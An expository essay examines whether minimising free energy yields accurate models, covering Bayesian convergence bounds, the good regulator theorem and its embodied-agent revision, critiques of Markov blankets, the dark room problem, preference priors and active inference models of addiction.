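Berk's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply here, because the tosses are not independent. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, prove a version that holds for every possible sequence of data, however the environment produces it. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and the observer thinks the observations are independent, her beliefs concentrate exponentially fast on the distributions that come close to minimising the KL divergence from the frequencies she has seen. They require a prior that doesn't give vanishingly little weight to any region it covers. Their result guarantees that the observer of the alternating coin will quickly converge on 0.5.

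Fudenberg and colleagues also use an alternating sequence to show how beliefs can fail to settle. If the only candidates are 1/4 and 3/4, and the observer starts by treating them as equally likely, the odds on 3/4 are 3 to 1 after every odd-numbered toss and return to 1 to 1 after every even-numbered one, so the observer never becomes sure of either.

This observer is unusually limited. Most discrete models in active inference include probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and an observer who linked each toss to the one before would soon discover the alternation. But suppose the coin then starts repeating the sequence heads, heads, tails, tails. Each result is now followed by heads half the time and tails half the time, so an observer who remembers only the last toss again ends up giving heads a probability of 0.5, with an average surprisal close to 0.693. For any fixed limit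 on memory, some longer pattern will look random, and more data of the same kind won't reveal it unless the form of the model also changes.

### When the argument works

For a passive observer, lower free energy leads to accurate predictions if all of these conditions hold:

- The environment's probabilities are stable enough for long-run averages to exist, and they don't depend on what the observer does.
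- Some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probability of each observation given all the earlier ones. Matching the overall frequencies is not enough.
- The prior gives positive probability to settings arbitrarily close to that one in KL divergence, and the model isn't so flexible that beliefs fail to concentrate.
- The gap between approximate and exact posterior is zero, or is the same for every setting of the parameters.
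- The observer has enough data, and learning finds the lowest free energy available instead of stopping at a local minimum.

If the true setting is missing but the other conditions hold, learning leads to the closest available model or moves among several that are equally close. To learn the true causes as well as predict correctly, the observer also needs a model in which no other setting would produce the same observations.

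In the best case, the guarantee is remarkably strong. Suppose that the observer considers a list of candidate models, that the true one is on it with prior probability w, and that her beliefs are exact. The probability she gives to any sequence is a weighted sum over the candidates, so it is at least w times the true probability. Taking logarithms,

her total surprisal ≤ surprisal under the true model + ln(1/w)

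This holds for any length of sequence, and the observations need not be independent. If she gave the truth a prior probability of one in a thousand, her expected extra surprisal over all her observations is at most 6.91 nats. Her predictions can't stay far from the truth for long, because the extra surprisal would soon add up to more than that. When the truth is one value of a continuous parameter, the total can keep growing, but in ordinary cases it grows so slowly that the average per observation still goes to zero. In the table for the 60% coin, the model with an unknown chance of heads is only 3.2 nats worse after 1,000 tosses than a model given the true chance from the start.

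The observer who assumes independent tosses gives the alternating coin a prior probability of zero, so ln(1/w) is infinite for her. Her extra surprisal grows by about 0.693 nats with every toss.

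## The argument that whatever survives must model its environment

The guarantee for learning needs an agent that learns and a prior that includes the truth. The argument from survival needs neither, and it runs as follows:

1. A system that persists keeps its states within certain bounds.
2. Its surroundings would push it out of those bounds, so it has to counteract them, or in other words regulate.
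3. Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.
4. Therefore, whatever persists is a model of its surroundings.

Some things persist without regulating anything. A granite boulder lasts for millions of years because it is hard. The need to regulate is much more plausible for organisms, which have to find food and keep their temperature steady. The argument then depends mostly on the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which is the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby.

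### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that responds to each state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and a good regulator makes that outcome vary as little as possible. Suppose a gardener wants his greenhouse to stay at 20 degrees. He lights the stove on cold days, does nothing on mild days and opens a vent on hot days. Opening either the left vent or the right vent brings the temperature to 20.

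If he always opens the left vent on hot days, each kind of weather has exactly one response. This gives a map from the weather to his actions, which makes him a model of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense. But he would regulate just as well if he opened the left vent on one hot day and the right vent on the next. No such map would then exist, because he would respond to hot weather in two different ways. The theorem excludes him in this case because he is "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore establishes only that some good regulators are models.

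Even where the theorem applies, a regulator may count as a model without carrying any information about its environment. In a cellar that stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather, the simplest good regulator does nothing. The map assigns the same inaction to every kind of weather, so nobody could learn about the weather by watching the regulator.

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and simple robots, have also built many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. A cart whose two light sensors drive its two wheels can steer towards a lamp, although nothing inside it resembles a map of the room.

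### From regulation to belief

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, including agents like the cart, in a deterministic setting where time passes in steps. They redefine having a model to mean that an observer can attribute beliefs to the agent that change consistently as it acts and senses.

A thermostat with two states, on and off, shows how the theorem works. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. A sensor then reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "warm" at 21 or above, and "neither" at 20. A report of "cold" turns the thermostat on, "warm" turns it off, and "neither" leaves it unchanged.

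The observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Here it might contain every combination in which the room is between 18 and 22 degrees. For an organism, the good set could concern the agent's own states, such as its body temperature, and the theorem still yields a model of the environment.

A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The thermostat has a regulating set of four combinations. The system goes from "on at 19" to "on at 20", then "off at 21", then "off at 20", and back to "on at 19". An agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.

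The belief map assigns to each state of the agent the environment states paired with it in the regulating set. When the thermostat is on, the observer attributes to it the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs list possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

The beliefs must also be consistent, which means they must change as a careful reasoner's would. A reasoner who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and that the heating was on would expect 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then reported "warm", she would conclude that it was 21. The thermostat turns off, and its new belief is "20 or 21". This is vaguer than her conclusion, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information as long as its belief still includes every possibility the evidence leaves open.

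The proof is short because the conditions in the two descriptions are equivalent. The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the attributed beliefs are consistent. The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when the agent always meets its goal according to those beliefs. So an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way.

This repairs the claim about good regulators but somewhat weakens the argument from survival, partly because the beliefs depend on the observer's choices. The same thermostat has a larger regulating set of eight combinations, in which "on" goes with any temperature from 18 to 21 and "off" with any from 19 to 22. An observer who chose this set would attribute vaguer beliefs to the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this and write that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

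The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief is the entire regulating set and never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as she eliminates suspects. They expect many systems of interest to fall between the two, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

The model also doesn't have to be of the agent's actual environment. The theorem implies that if an agent would regulate successfully in some environment, an observer can interpret it as having a model of that environment. A thermostat in a shop window, with no heater to control, can therefore have a good model of a house where it has never been installed.

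### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle, which reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates it. The setting has a controller, the system it controls (called the plant), and an environment that disturbs the plant but that neither can influence.

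A street lamp might have a clock and a light sensor. The street is the plant, and the sun's daily cycle is the environment. If the street is ever dark, or the lamp is on in daylight, the sensor resets the clock. Once the clock is right, the lamp follows only the clock.

The principle assumes that the controller eventually succeeds from any starting point and from then on runs independently of the plant. The clock then meets the definition of a model, because a map from the whole system to the clock preserves the transitions, like the map from the lighthouse lamp to the sailor's two states.

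At this stage, the clock models the sun, the street and the clock together. To show that it models the sun alone, control theorists also assume that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to justify. They also consider it a strong assumption that a successful controller runs on its own, since a controller that has to respond to noise violates it. The thermostat violates it too, because it needs its sensor every minute.

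Baltieri and colleagues obtain beliefs by inverting the map. When the clock shows nine, its belief is the set of system states that the map sends to nine. They prove that these beliefs follow a degenerate form of Bayesian updating in which observations never change them. A controller that satisfies the internal model principle thus has a model in the sense that a good clock has one, since it predicts one regular disturbance without needing new information.

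### Competence at many goals

The ability to achieve many different goals is better evidence than survival that an agent has a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent with this ability must have learned such a model, and includes an algorithm for recovering the model from the agent.

A simplified case shows how an agent's choices between goals can reveal its model. Suppose an agent is about to push a sticky door 100 times and can choose between the task of having it open more than k times and the task of having it open k times or fewer. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If it switches from one task to the other when k is about 70, its choices imply that a push succeeds about 70% of the time. With a single push, its choice would show only whether it treats the chance as above or below one half. An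 agent with more varied and demanding goals needs to get more of the environment's probabilities right.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. But both papers are about agents with general competence, and survival doesn't require that. A limpet can survive storms by clinging to its rock, but an observer would learn very little from this about what it would do if it had to achieve anything else.

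### Tracking across a Markov blanket

The physical version of the free energy principle is meant to derive inference from persistence without mentioning goals. It concerns a noisy system that has settled into a steady state, in which every combination of states has a fixed long-run probability. Theorists divide the system's states into internal states, external states and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. It is a Markov blanket if the internal and external states are statistically independent given the state of the blanket.

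In a deep lake, the water at the bottom can be treated as the internal state, the air as the external state and the surface layer as the blanket. Suppose that when the surface is 4 degrees above its average temperature, the bottom is most likely to be 1 degree above its own average and the air 8 degrees above. If other departures from average are in the same proportion, each most likely bottom temperature corresponds to a most likely air temperature. In some versions of the principle, this correspondence is called a synchronisation map. Under further assumptions, the average motion of the internal state lowers a free energy, and the bottom of the lake looks as if it were inferring the air temperature.

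The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry calls this tracking, and claims only that the two sides appear this way from outside. The lake has a model in the "very trivial sense" described in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022). In that sense, everything coupled to another thing models it, because the state of one provides an estimate of the state of the other.

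The term "generative model" also changes meaning here. For the woman in the ground-floor flat, p was her own distribution, and it could be wrong about the building. In the physical version, the generative model is the joint distribution of the system and its surroundings in their steady state, so it contains the environment's actual probabilities and is accurate by definition. It remains uncertain whether this distribution belongs to the system in any sense that would matter to a theory of knowledge.

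*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), which presents the proponents' view, calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and describes it as an account of things defined in a particular way. Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues from this that the principle can't imply that organisms learn models of their surroundings. He imagines a simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment and has no machinery for learning, and points out that the principle applies to it too. One commenter replied that by the principle's standards even a rock learns, because its temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. The claim is then true, but only because "learns" has lost most of its usual meaning.

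### Technical objections and replies

Some critics also dispute the mathematics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) show in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that the literature contains two different definitions of a Markov blanket. In one, external states don't act directly on internal or active states, and internal states don't act directly on external or sensory states. The other is the statistical independence described above. Biehl and colleagues construct small systems that satisfy each definition without the other.

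The lake suggests why a system can meet one definition and not another. Even if the air affects the bottom only through the surface, today's surface temperature doesn't record last week's. So on a day when the surface is at its average temperature, unusually warm water at the bottom may still be evidence that last week was hot, and therefore evidence about the air temperature now.

Biehl and colleagues also examine Friston's original argument that internal states encode a belief about external ones. They give counterexamples in which no belief that depends only on the internal states makes the system's motion a descent on free energy. Where such a belief exists, the argument requires it to equal the true posterior, which is the actual distribution of external states given all the others. Friston reasoned that the divergence between this belief and the posterior doesn't change with the internal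 state, so it must be at its minimum of zero. But Biehl and colleagues show that the divergence can be constant and arbitrarily large.

Later versions of the principle associate the belief with the most likely internal state for a given state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues agree that this avoids their counterexamples but reply that the blanket alone now determines the belief. In the lake, an observer could calculate it from the surface temperature without measuring the bottom. It is then unclear why the belief should belong to the inside of the system. Friston and his collaborators responded to the critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020).

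Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) ask in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* how often the required conditions hold. They study the simplest suitable systems, which are linear and have weak connections between their parts. In these systems, the conditions hold only if the agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. Living things rarely meet that requirement. A plant, for example, responds to the sun without affecting it.

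They also find that the synchronisation map doesn't depend on a Markov blanket. In a linear system, almost any variable that correlates with both sides can supply such a map. In the lake example, the number of bathers on the shore could supply one because it rises with the temperature of the air and the water, even though the bathers don't separate the air from the water.

Aguilera and colleagues' most serious objection is that the principle describes the average motion of all the trajectories that pass through a given blanket state, while an actual system follows one trajectory, and where it goes next depends on where it has been. They give an example in which the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average motion points away from it. In their approximation for weakly connected systems, the two descriptions agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes the environment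 without affecting it, which is a poor fit for a theory of organisms that survive by acting.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, reply that the critique misinterprets surprisal and free energy, especially their gradients and minima. They also credit the critique with improving the field's understanding of the principle's scope. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the derivations he discusses are largely correct but denies that they are fatal to the principle. He agrees that the version based on states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. This conjecture justifies further work on the principle, but it can't yet support the claim that whatever persists must model its environment.

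These criticisms apply to the attempt to derive agents that minimise free energy from the mere fact that something persists. Biehl and colleagues emphasise that the criticisms do not affect active inference models in which the modeller builds an agent to minimise free energy.

### Can such a model be false?

If an observer infers a system's model from the fact that the system persists, it is hard to see how the model could be wrong. Ramstead and colleagues come close to saying that it can't be wrong for long. In their account, a system with a bad model will probably drift into states uncharacteristic of it, like a fish out of water, and so cease to exist as that kind of thing. But people misjudge distances and mistake strangers for friends every day and survive, so an account of models must allow for mistakes that aren't fatal.

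Ramstead and colleagues allow for degrees of error, because free energy includes the divergence of a system's belief from the true posterior. By this standard, the woman who hears creaks from an empty flat is badly wrong, because she assigns a probability of 0.818 to somebody being home when the true probability is zero, which makes the divergence infinite. But on this account the generative model is the true distribution, so only her passing belief can be false. The account therefore can't describe a standing error, such as the child's view of how refrigerator lights work.

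The theorem of Virgo and colleagues allows a different kind of error. The beliefs attributed to the thermostat are true by construction as long as it stays in its regulating set, but they can be false outside it. If strong sunshine heats the room to 26 degrees and the thermostat turns off, its belief that the room is at 20 or 21 is false. A minute later the sensor reports "warm" at 25 degrees, a reading the belief had ruled out, so the thermostat seems to have made a genuine mistake and then received evidence of it.

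However, whether a belief is mistaken can depend on the observer. Suppose sunshine warms the room to only 21 degrees while the thermostat is still on. An observer who chose the set of four combinations would call the thermostat's belief false, since "on" then means 19 or 20, but one who chose the set of eight would call it true, since "on" then means anything from 18 to 21.

Biology might determine which good set to use. Virgo and colleagues suggest that, for an organism, the good set could represent a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. An error would then be a failure to do what kept the organism's ancestors alive. This makes the standard less arbitrary, but it is still a standard of success, which the forager who avoids every mushroom would meet.

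Kiefer and Hohwy try to locate error inside the agent, as the gap between its belief and the exact posterior of its own model. An agent can then be wrong and still survive, and their account doesn't require an outside observer to compare the agent with the world.

Suppose a swimmer sees a dark shape in a river. Her model assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to a crocodile and 0.9 to a log, and on that model crocodiles look like this 80% of the time and logs 10% of the time. The exact posterior probability of a crocodile is 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.471. If she panics and becomes certain that it is a crocodile, the gap between her belief and the exact posterior is −ln 0.471, or about 0.754 nats. The gap is the same whether the shape is a log or a crocodile, so the measure penalises her belief even when it is true.

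The measure therefore detects poor reasoning, which can still lead to a true belief. The woman under the empty flat reasons well, so her gap is zero, but her belief is false. An agent also can't generally tell how much of its free energy is the gap and how much is surprisal. It can calculate the total, but both parts depend on p(o), which it can't compute.

One could amend the account to call a belief false if some alternative would give lower free energy over all future observations. That works for the swimmer, who will soon see whether the shape moves, but not for the child, who can open the refrigerator every day for the rest of her life and always find the light on.

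## The prior: belief and preference in one distribution

In active inference, some priors represent what the agent considers likely, and evidence can usually correct them. Others represent what the agent seeks, and these are useful only if they change little in response to evidence. Both are written as probabilities, which is much of the reason it is hard to say whether low free energy means an accurate model.

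### When evidence overcomes a prior

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) illustrates Bayesian inference with a farmer who judges the quality of her soil from her crop yields. Suppose she starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against her soil being acid. In her model, a poor harvest has a probability of 0.6 on acid soil and 0.3 on good soil, so each poor harvest doubles the odds that the soil is acid. After ten in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, slightly better than even, and after twenty they are more than 1,000 to 1 in favour. If she had started at a million to one against, she would have needed only twenty poor harvests to reach even odds, because the number of doublings needed grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against.

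Real evidence is rarely so one-sided. Even on acid soil, four harvests in ten are good, and each good one multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. If the soil is acid and her likelihood is correct, her log odds rise by 0.192 per harvest on average, so she will need about 36 harvests to reach even odds, which at one harvest a year is most of a working life.

Still, the prior eventually stops mattering in practice. A neighbour who began with even odds will always have odds a thousand times higher than hers. But after a hundred typical harvests on acid soil, her odds will be about 219,000 to 1 in favour, and the difference will no longer affect what either of them does.

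Observations wash out a prior only if they are more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The child's and the adult's models of the refrigerator light both predict a lit interior whenever the door opens, so the initial odds between them never change.

A prior of zero is also permanent, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. A belief that gives any positive probability to a state with a prior of zero has infinite complexity, so an agent that minimises free energy will never adopt it. Few people would knowingly give anything a prior of zero, but everything left out of a model has that prior. If the farmer has never heard of the tiny worms that attack roots, a run of bad harvests will only change how probable she finds the explanations she already has.

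### Preferences written as probabilities

Most theories of decision keep beliefs separate from utilities, which measure how much an agent wants each outcome. Active inference replaces utilities with a preference prior. In *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues (2014) give the example of a drinker who, offered hot chocolate and Guinness, would choose hot chocolate three times in four. His goals are then the probabilities 0.75 for hot chocolate and 0.25 for Guinness, and he acts to make the outcome as unsurprising as possible under them. They distinguish these goals from his knowledge of what his actions lead to, such as which bus will take him to a nice pub.

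The notation makes this distinction easy to miss. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that the literature often writes P(o) both for the agent's preferences and for the probability its model assigns to an observation, although the two usually differ. Suppose the drinker knows that his local pub serves hot chocolate on only one visit in twenty. When he gets a cup, its surprisal is low under his preferences (0.288 nats) because he wanted it, but high under his forecast (2.996 nats) because he didn't expect it.

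Gottwald and Braun examine how active inference combines an agent's generative model with its preference prior, which they call the desired distribution. To choose actions by minimising free energy, the agent has to merge the two into a single reference function, then fit its beliefs and action probabilities to that function. Gottwald and Braun find two main proposals for merging the model and the prior.

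One proposal is to multiply the generative model by the desired distribution. Suppose a walker is choosing between a valley, where she thinks the probability of sun is 0.3, and the coast, where she thinks it is 0.6. She starts with no leaning towards either place, and her desired distribution assigns 0.9 to sun and 0.1 to rain.

| Outcome | Model | Desired | Product | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
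| Valley, sun | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.293 |
| Valley, rain | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Coast, sun | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.587 |
| Coast, rain | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.043 |

The coast now has a probability of 0.63, so the method favours the sensible choice. But the total probability of sun is 0.88, although she knows of nowhere with a better chance than 0.6. Gottwald and Braun show that this proposal is a special case of control as inference, a machine learning method in which a planner assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions would have led to success. On that reading, 0.88 is the correct probability of sun given that the trip goes well. It becomes a false belief if she uses it as a forecast, for example to decide whether to take a raincoat.

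The other, more popular proposal uses expected free energy to change only the probabilities of actions. For each possible action, the agent forms its beliefs about states by minimising a free energy that leaves out its preferences, so the walker would still give the coast a 0.6 chance of sun. However, Gottwald and Braun point out that perception and action then minimise two different free energies, and that the method's designers impose this separation rather than derive it from the mathematics. In their simulations of an agent crossing a grid, different ways of merging beliefs and preferences produce very different behaviour, and there is no first principle for choosing between them.

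Whether wanting something distorts an agent's beliefs about it therefore depends on a design choice. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. At the minimum of free energy, an agent without preferences has beliefs that suit the evidence (an epistemic fit), while an agent with preferences is also in a situation that suits its needs (a pragmatic fit). The claim that minimising free energy makes a model accurate is therefore most plausible for agents without preferences, and no organism is such an agent, because every organism has needs.

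### Body temperature

For some bodily variables, a single prior is both an expectation and a target. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* treats the set point of a homeostatic process, such as temperature control, as the mean of a prior belief about the state the body should be in. The variance of the prior corresponds to the range the body can tolerate, so vital quantities such as blood oxygen have very narrow priors.

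Suppose a man caught in sleet has a body temperature of 35 degrees. The prior has a mean of 37 and a precision of 9, and his internal sensors give a reading of 35 with a precision of 1. The belief that minimises free energy is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

(9 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 10 = 36.8

This belief is 1.8 degrees too high. Moving it closer to the reading would increase free energy, because the prior is very precise. The remaining error can shrink only if the reading changes, so he shivers and looks for shelter. The last column of the table shows the part of free energy that depends on the reading, which is half the sum of the precision-weighted squared errors.

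| Actual temperature and reading | Belief | Error in belief | Free energy from errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| 36 | 36.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 37 | 37.0 | 0 | 0 |

The belief becomes true as he warms up, because his temperature moves most of the way towards it. If shivering fails and his temperature falls to 30 degrees, the belief drops only to 36.3, which is 6.3 degrees too high. So a false belief of this kind becomes true only when the action it prompts succeeds.

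Repeated readings would outweigh an ordinary prior about a fixed temperature. A hundred independent readings of 35, for example, would bring the belief down to 35.2. The set point persists because his body applies it again to each reading.

Free energy also doesn't measure how accurate the belief is. If the precisions were reversed, with 1 for the prior and 9 for the reading, the belief would be 35.2, which is nearly right. The free energy would be the same, because the surprisal of the reading depends on the sum of the two variances, which is 1/9 + 1 in both cases. In this simple model, the pressure to warm up would also be the same, so he doesn't need a badly mistaken belief to act.

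The argument that action requires a false belief is stronger for voluntary movement. According to active inference, a person lifts her arm by predicting the sensations of an arm that is already rising, and her reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match. The prediction is false at first, and her senses provide evidence that the arm is still. If she gave that evidence its usual weight, she would revise the prediction and her arm would not move. Proponents conclude that the brain must briefly reduce the precision of these sensory signals so that the prediction lasts long enough to cause the movement. The body's built-in set points need less protection because ordinary experience doesn't revise them.

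*Interoceptive accuracy moderates the response to a glucose load* applies the same idea to signals from inside the body, where the relative precision of the prediction and the signal determines which one changes. The false prediction behind a movement is useful and may last less than a second. But to move by minimising free energy, an agent must briefly hold beliefs about its own body that are less accurate than its senses would allow.

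### The dark room

If agents act to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there? Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this puzzle through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Similar behaviour can arise in simulations. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers whatever its own model predicts with certainty. Under the usual rule for choosing actions, it would keep to the places it could already predict. Changing a scaling parameter makes it instead choose actions that it expects to improve its model.

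Friston and colleagues reply that the puzzle comes from misunderstanding surprise, which is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this as the difference between the entropy of an agent's states and their average surprisal under its model. A dark room has low entropy because nothing happens there. But most animals have priors, innate or learned, under which a long stay in a dark room is very improbable, so they leave.

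This reply works only if the animal's prior doesn't adjust to its experience. Suppose one in a hundred of an animal's past hours was dark, so its prior gives an hour in darkness a probability of 0.01. Its first hour in the room has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. If it updates its prior by counting hours, then after 1,000 hours in the dark it will give the next dark hour a probability of 0.91, with a surprisal of 0.09 nats. An animal that learned the true frequencies of its observations would get used to the room, so it will be driven out only if its prior stays wrong about how it spends its time.

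In 2020, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published an exchange about whether this reply explains anything. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone reject the idea that hunger would drive the agent out, citing the philosopher Colin Klein's point that somebody lying in the dark could accurately predict their hunger and eventual death. They accept that a prior against lingering in dark rooms would solve the problem, but they worry that such priors could explain anything. For example, one could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, to which Noam Chomsky objected that an explanation that fits every possible behaviour explains none of them.

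They also ask why a mismatch should lead an agent to act. On Andy Clark's account, a thirsty person's desire for water is a prediction that she is drinking. She could remove the error by drinking, but it would be easier to predict that she won't drink. Supposing that she can't revise the prediction doesn't help much, because people do go without water when it is unsafe or when they are fasting.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that agents need optimistic predictions, some of them built in. An animal may keep expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this expectation keeps it foraging. Precision determines which expectations give way. A hunger striker's ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than her expectations about her body. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics but does badly may revise that expectation. They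 accept that optimism reduces accuracy, but note that depression seems to go with both greater realism and less motivation, which suggests that some inaccuracy is useful.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply by imagining a room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and everything else a body needs. Few people would want to stay there either. If optimism also means expecting friends and hikes, it seems to bring back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. An ascetic's prediction of a day of solitary meditation is optimistic because he wants it to come true. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, similarly doubts that a theory without desires, drives or reward signals can explain motivation in a biologically plausible way.

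Pessimistic predictions are even harder for the theory to explain. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash and ask her friends to watch her. If predictions fulfilled themselves, expecting to drink too much would make her drink more. The formal models can easily handle this by giving heavy drinking a high probability in her forecast and a low one in her preference prior. But this uses two separate distributions, which function much like a belief and a desire.

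Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising expected free energy will leave the dark room out of curiosity, because it expects to learn something outside, even if it meets more surprises at first. This reply is the most favourable to accuracy, since the agent leaves to improve its model. But it depends on the form of expected free energy, and Seth and colleagues acknowledge several versions, which they think experiments could tell apart. Sun and Firestone object that the reply doesn't specify a time horizon, and that it can't explain why people replay a favourite song or why a dying patient finally takes the trip of a lifetime.

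A recent review of the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* defends the principle against philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's new statement of the problem. The reviewer again argues that surprise is relative to a model, and adds that models differ between species and individuals, so each case needs its own assessment. That is correct, but it answers the charge of triviality only if we can identify an agent's priors without inferring them from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

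### Addiction as optimal inference

Computational psychiatry uses models of this kind to study mental illness and tries to identify individual people's priors. In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) suggest that people with addictions may reason correctly from a poor model, in which case the fault lies in what they assume.

Their example is a game in which a player starts with an offer of 9 to 35 pence and can accept it or wait for an offer of 80 pence. In each round that she waits, the low offer may disappear, turn into the high offer or stay as it is. The longer she waits, the more likely she is to lose the low offer and the less likely she is to get the high one. A game lasts four or eight rounds.

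A wrong belief about the risk is enough to produce poor choices, even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose she has an offer of 20 pence and can wait one more round. The chance of the high offer is 0.1, and the chance of losing everything is 0.4. On average, waiting is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 18 pence, so she should accept. If she believes that the chance of losing is only 0.1, she will value waiting at 0.1 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 24 pence and wait.

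Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated 256 games for each of several settings of two priors. The first was the player's belief about how quickly the risk of losing the offer rises. Players who underestimated this rate waited too long, much as pathological gamblers are overconfident of winning. The second was prior precision, which here means confidence that a plan will succeed. Players with low precision behaved more erratically and accepted too early. Schwartenbeck and colleagues propose that addiction combines low precision with an underestimate of risk, whereas people with obsessive-compulsive disorder might accept early because they overestimate the risk.

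The paper illustrates these hypotheses with simulations and reports no games played by people with addictions. It also doesn't explain how the priors develop, which matters because a regular gambler sees plenty of losses, and these should correct a merely optimistic prior. Even so, the proposal contradicts any simple link between low free energy and accuracy, since it describes agents who minimise free energy as well as anyone and still have a model that serves them badly.

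### A prior for every behaviour

Schwartenbeck and colleagues support their approach with the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns rules for choosing actions based on data, given a loss function that assigns a loss to each action in each state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior.

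The literature often states this more broadly. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that any behaviour a loss function can describe is optimal under some prior. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (Chamberlin, 2023) extends the claim to any behaviour. Wald's theorem is narrower. If one rule does worse than another in every state, no prior will make the worse rule optimal, although a different loss function might.

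If both the prior and the loss function can vary, almost any behaviour can look rational. Suppose a man takes an umbrella. He may think that rain has a probability of 0.6 and that getting wet is twice as bad as carrying the umbrella, or that rain has a probability of 0.15 and that getting wet is eight times as bad. In both cases, leaving the umbrella at home is on average 1.2 times as bad as carrying it, so we can't tell from his choice whether he is pessimistic about the weather or just hates getting wet. Writing his dislike of rain as a second prior doesn't remove this ambiguity.

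Chamberlin treats the theorem as a tool for therapy. A therapist can ask which belief would make a client's symptom a sensible response, then arrange experiences that reveal the belief. This may well be useful. But because the theorem leads the therapist to expect such a belief in every case, finding a plausible candidate is weak evidence that the client holds it.

The usual answer to this worry is to estimate priors from data. In an earlier experiment with the offer game, Schwartenbeck and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate their prior precision, beliefs about risk and sensitivity to money. Participants with higher estimated precision waited longer for the high offer, but this is only mild support because the estimates came from the same choices. They also found that activity in dopamine-producing regions of the midbrain tracked the changes in precision that the model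 predicted for each participant, which is better evidence because the fitting procedure did not guarantee it.

Comparing rival models is another way to make the approach testable. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a study in which volunteers rated painful stimuli before and after a sham treatment. The best model for people who showed no placebo response combined current sensations with earlier ratings, while a model that ignored current sensations did better for those who did respond. Either model could have done better in both groups, so the result is evidence about how the groups differ. Researchers can use estimates like these to find out which model a person uses, but they still have to compare that model with the environment to learn whether it is accurate.

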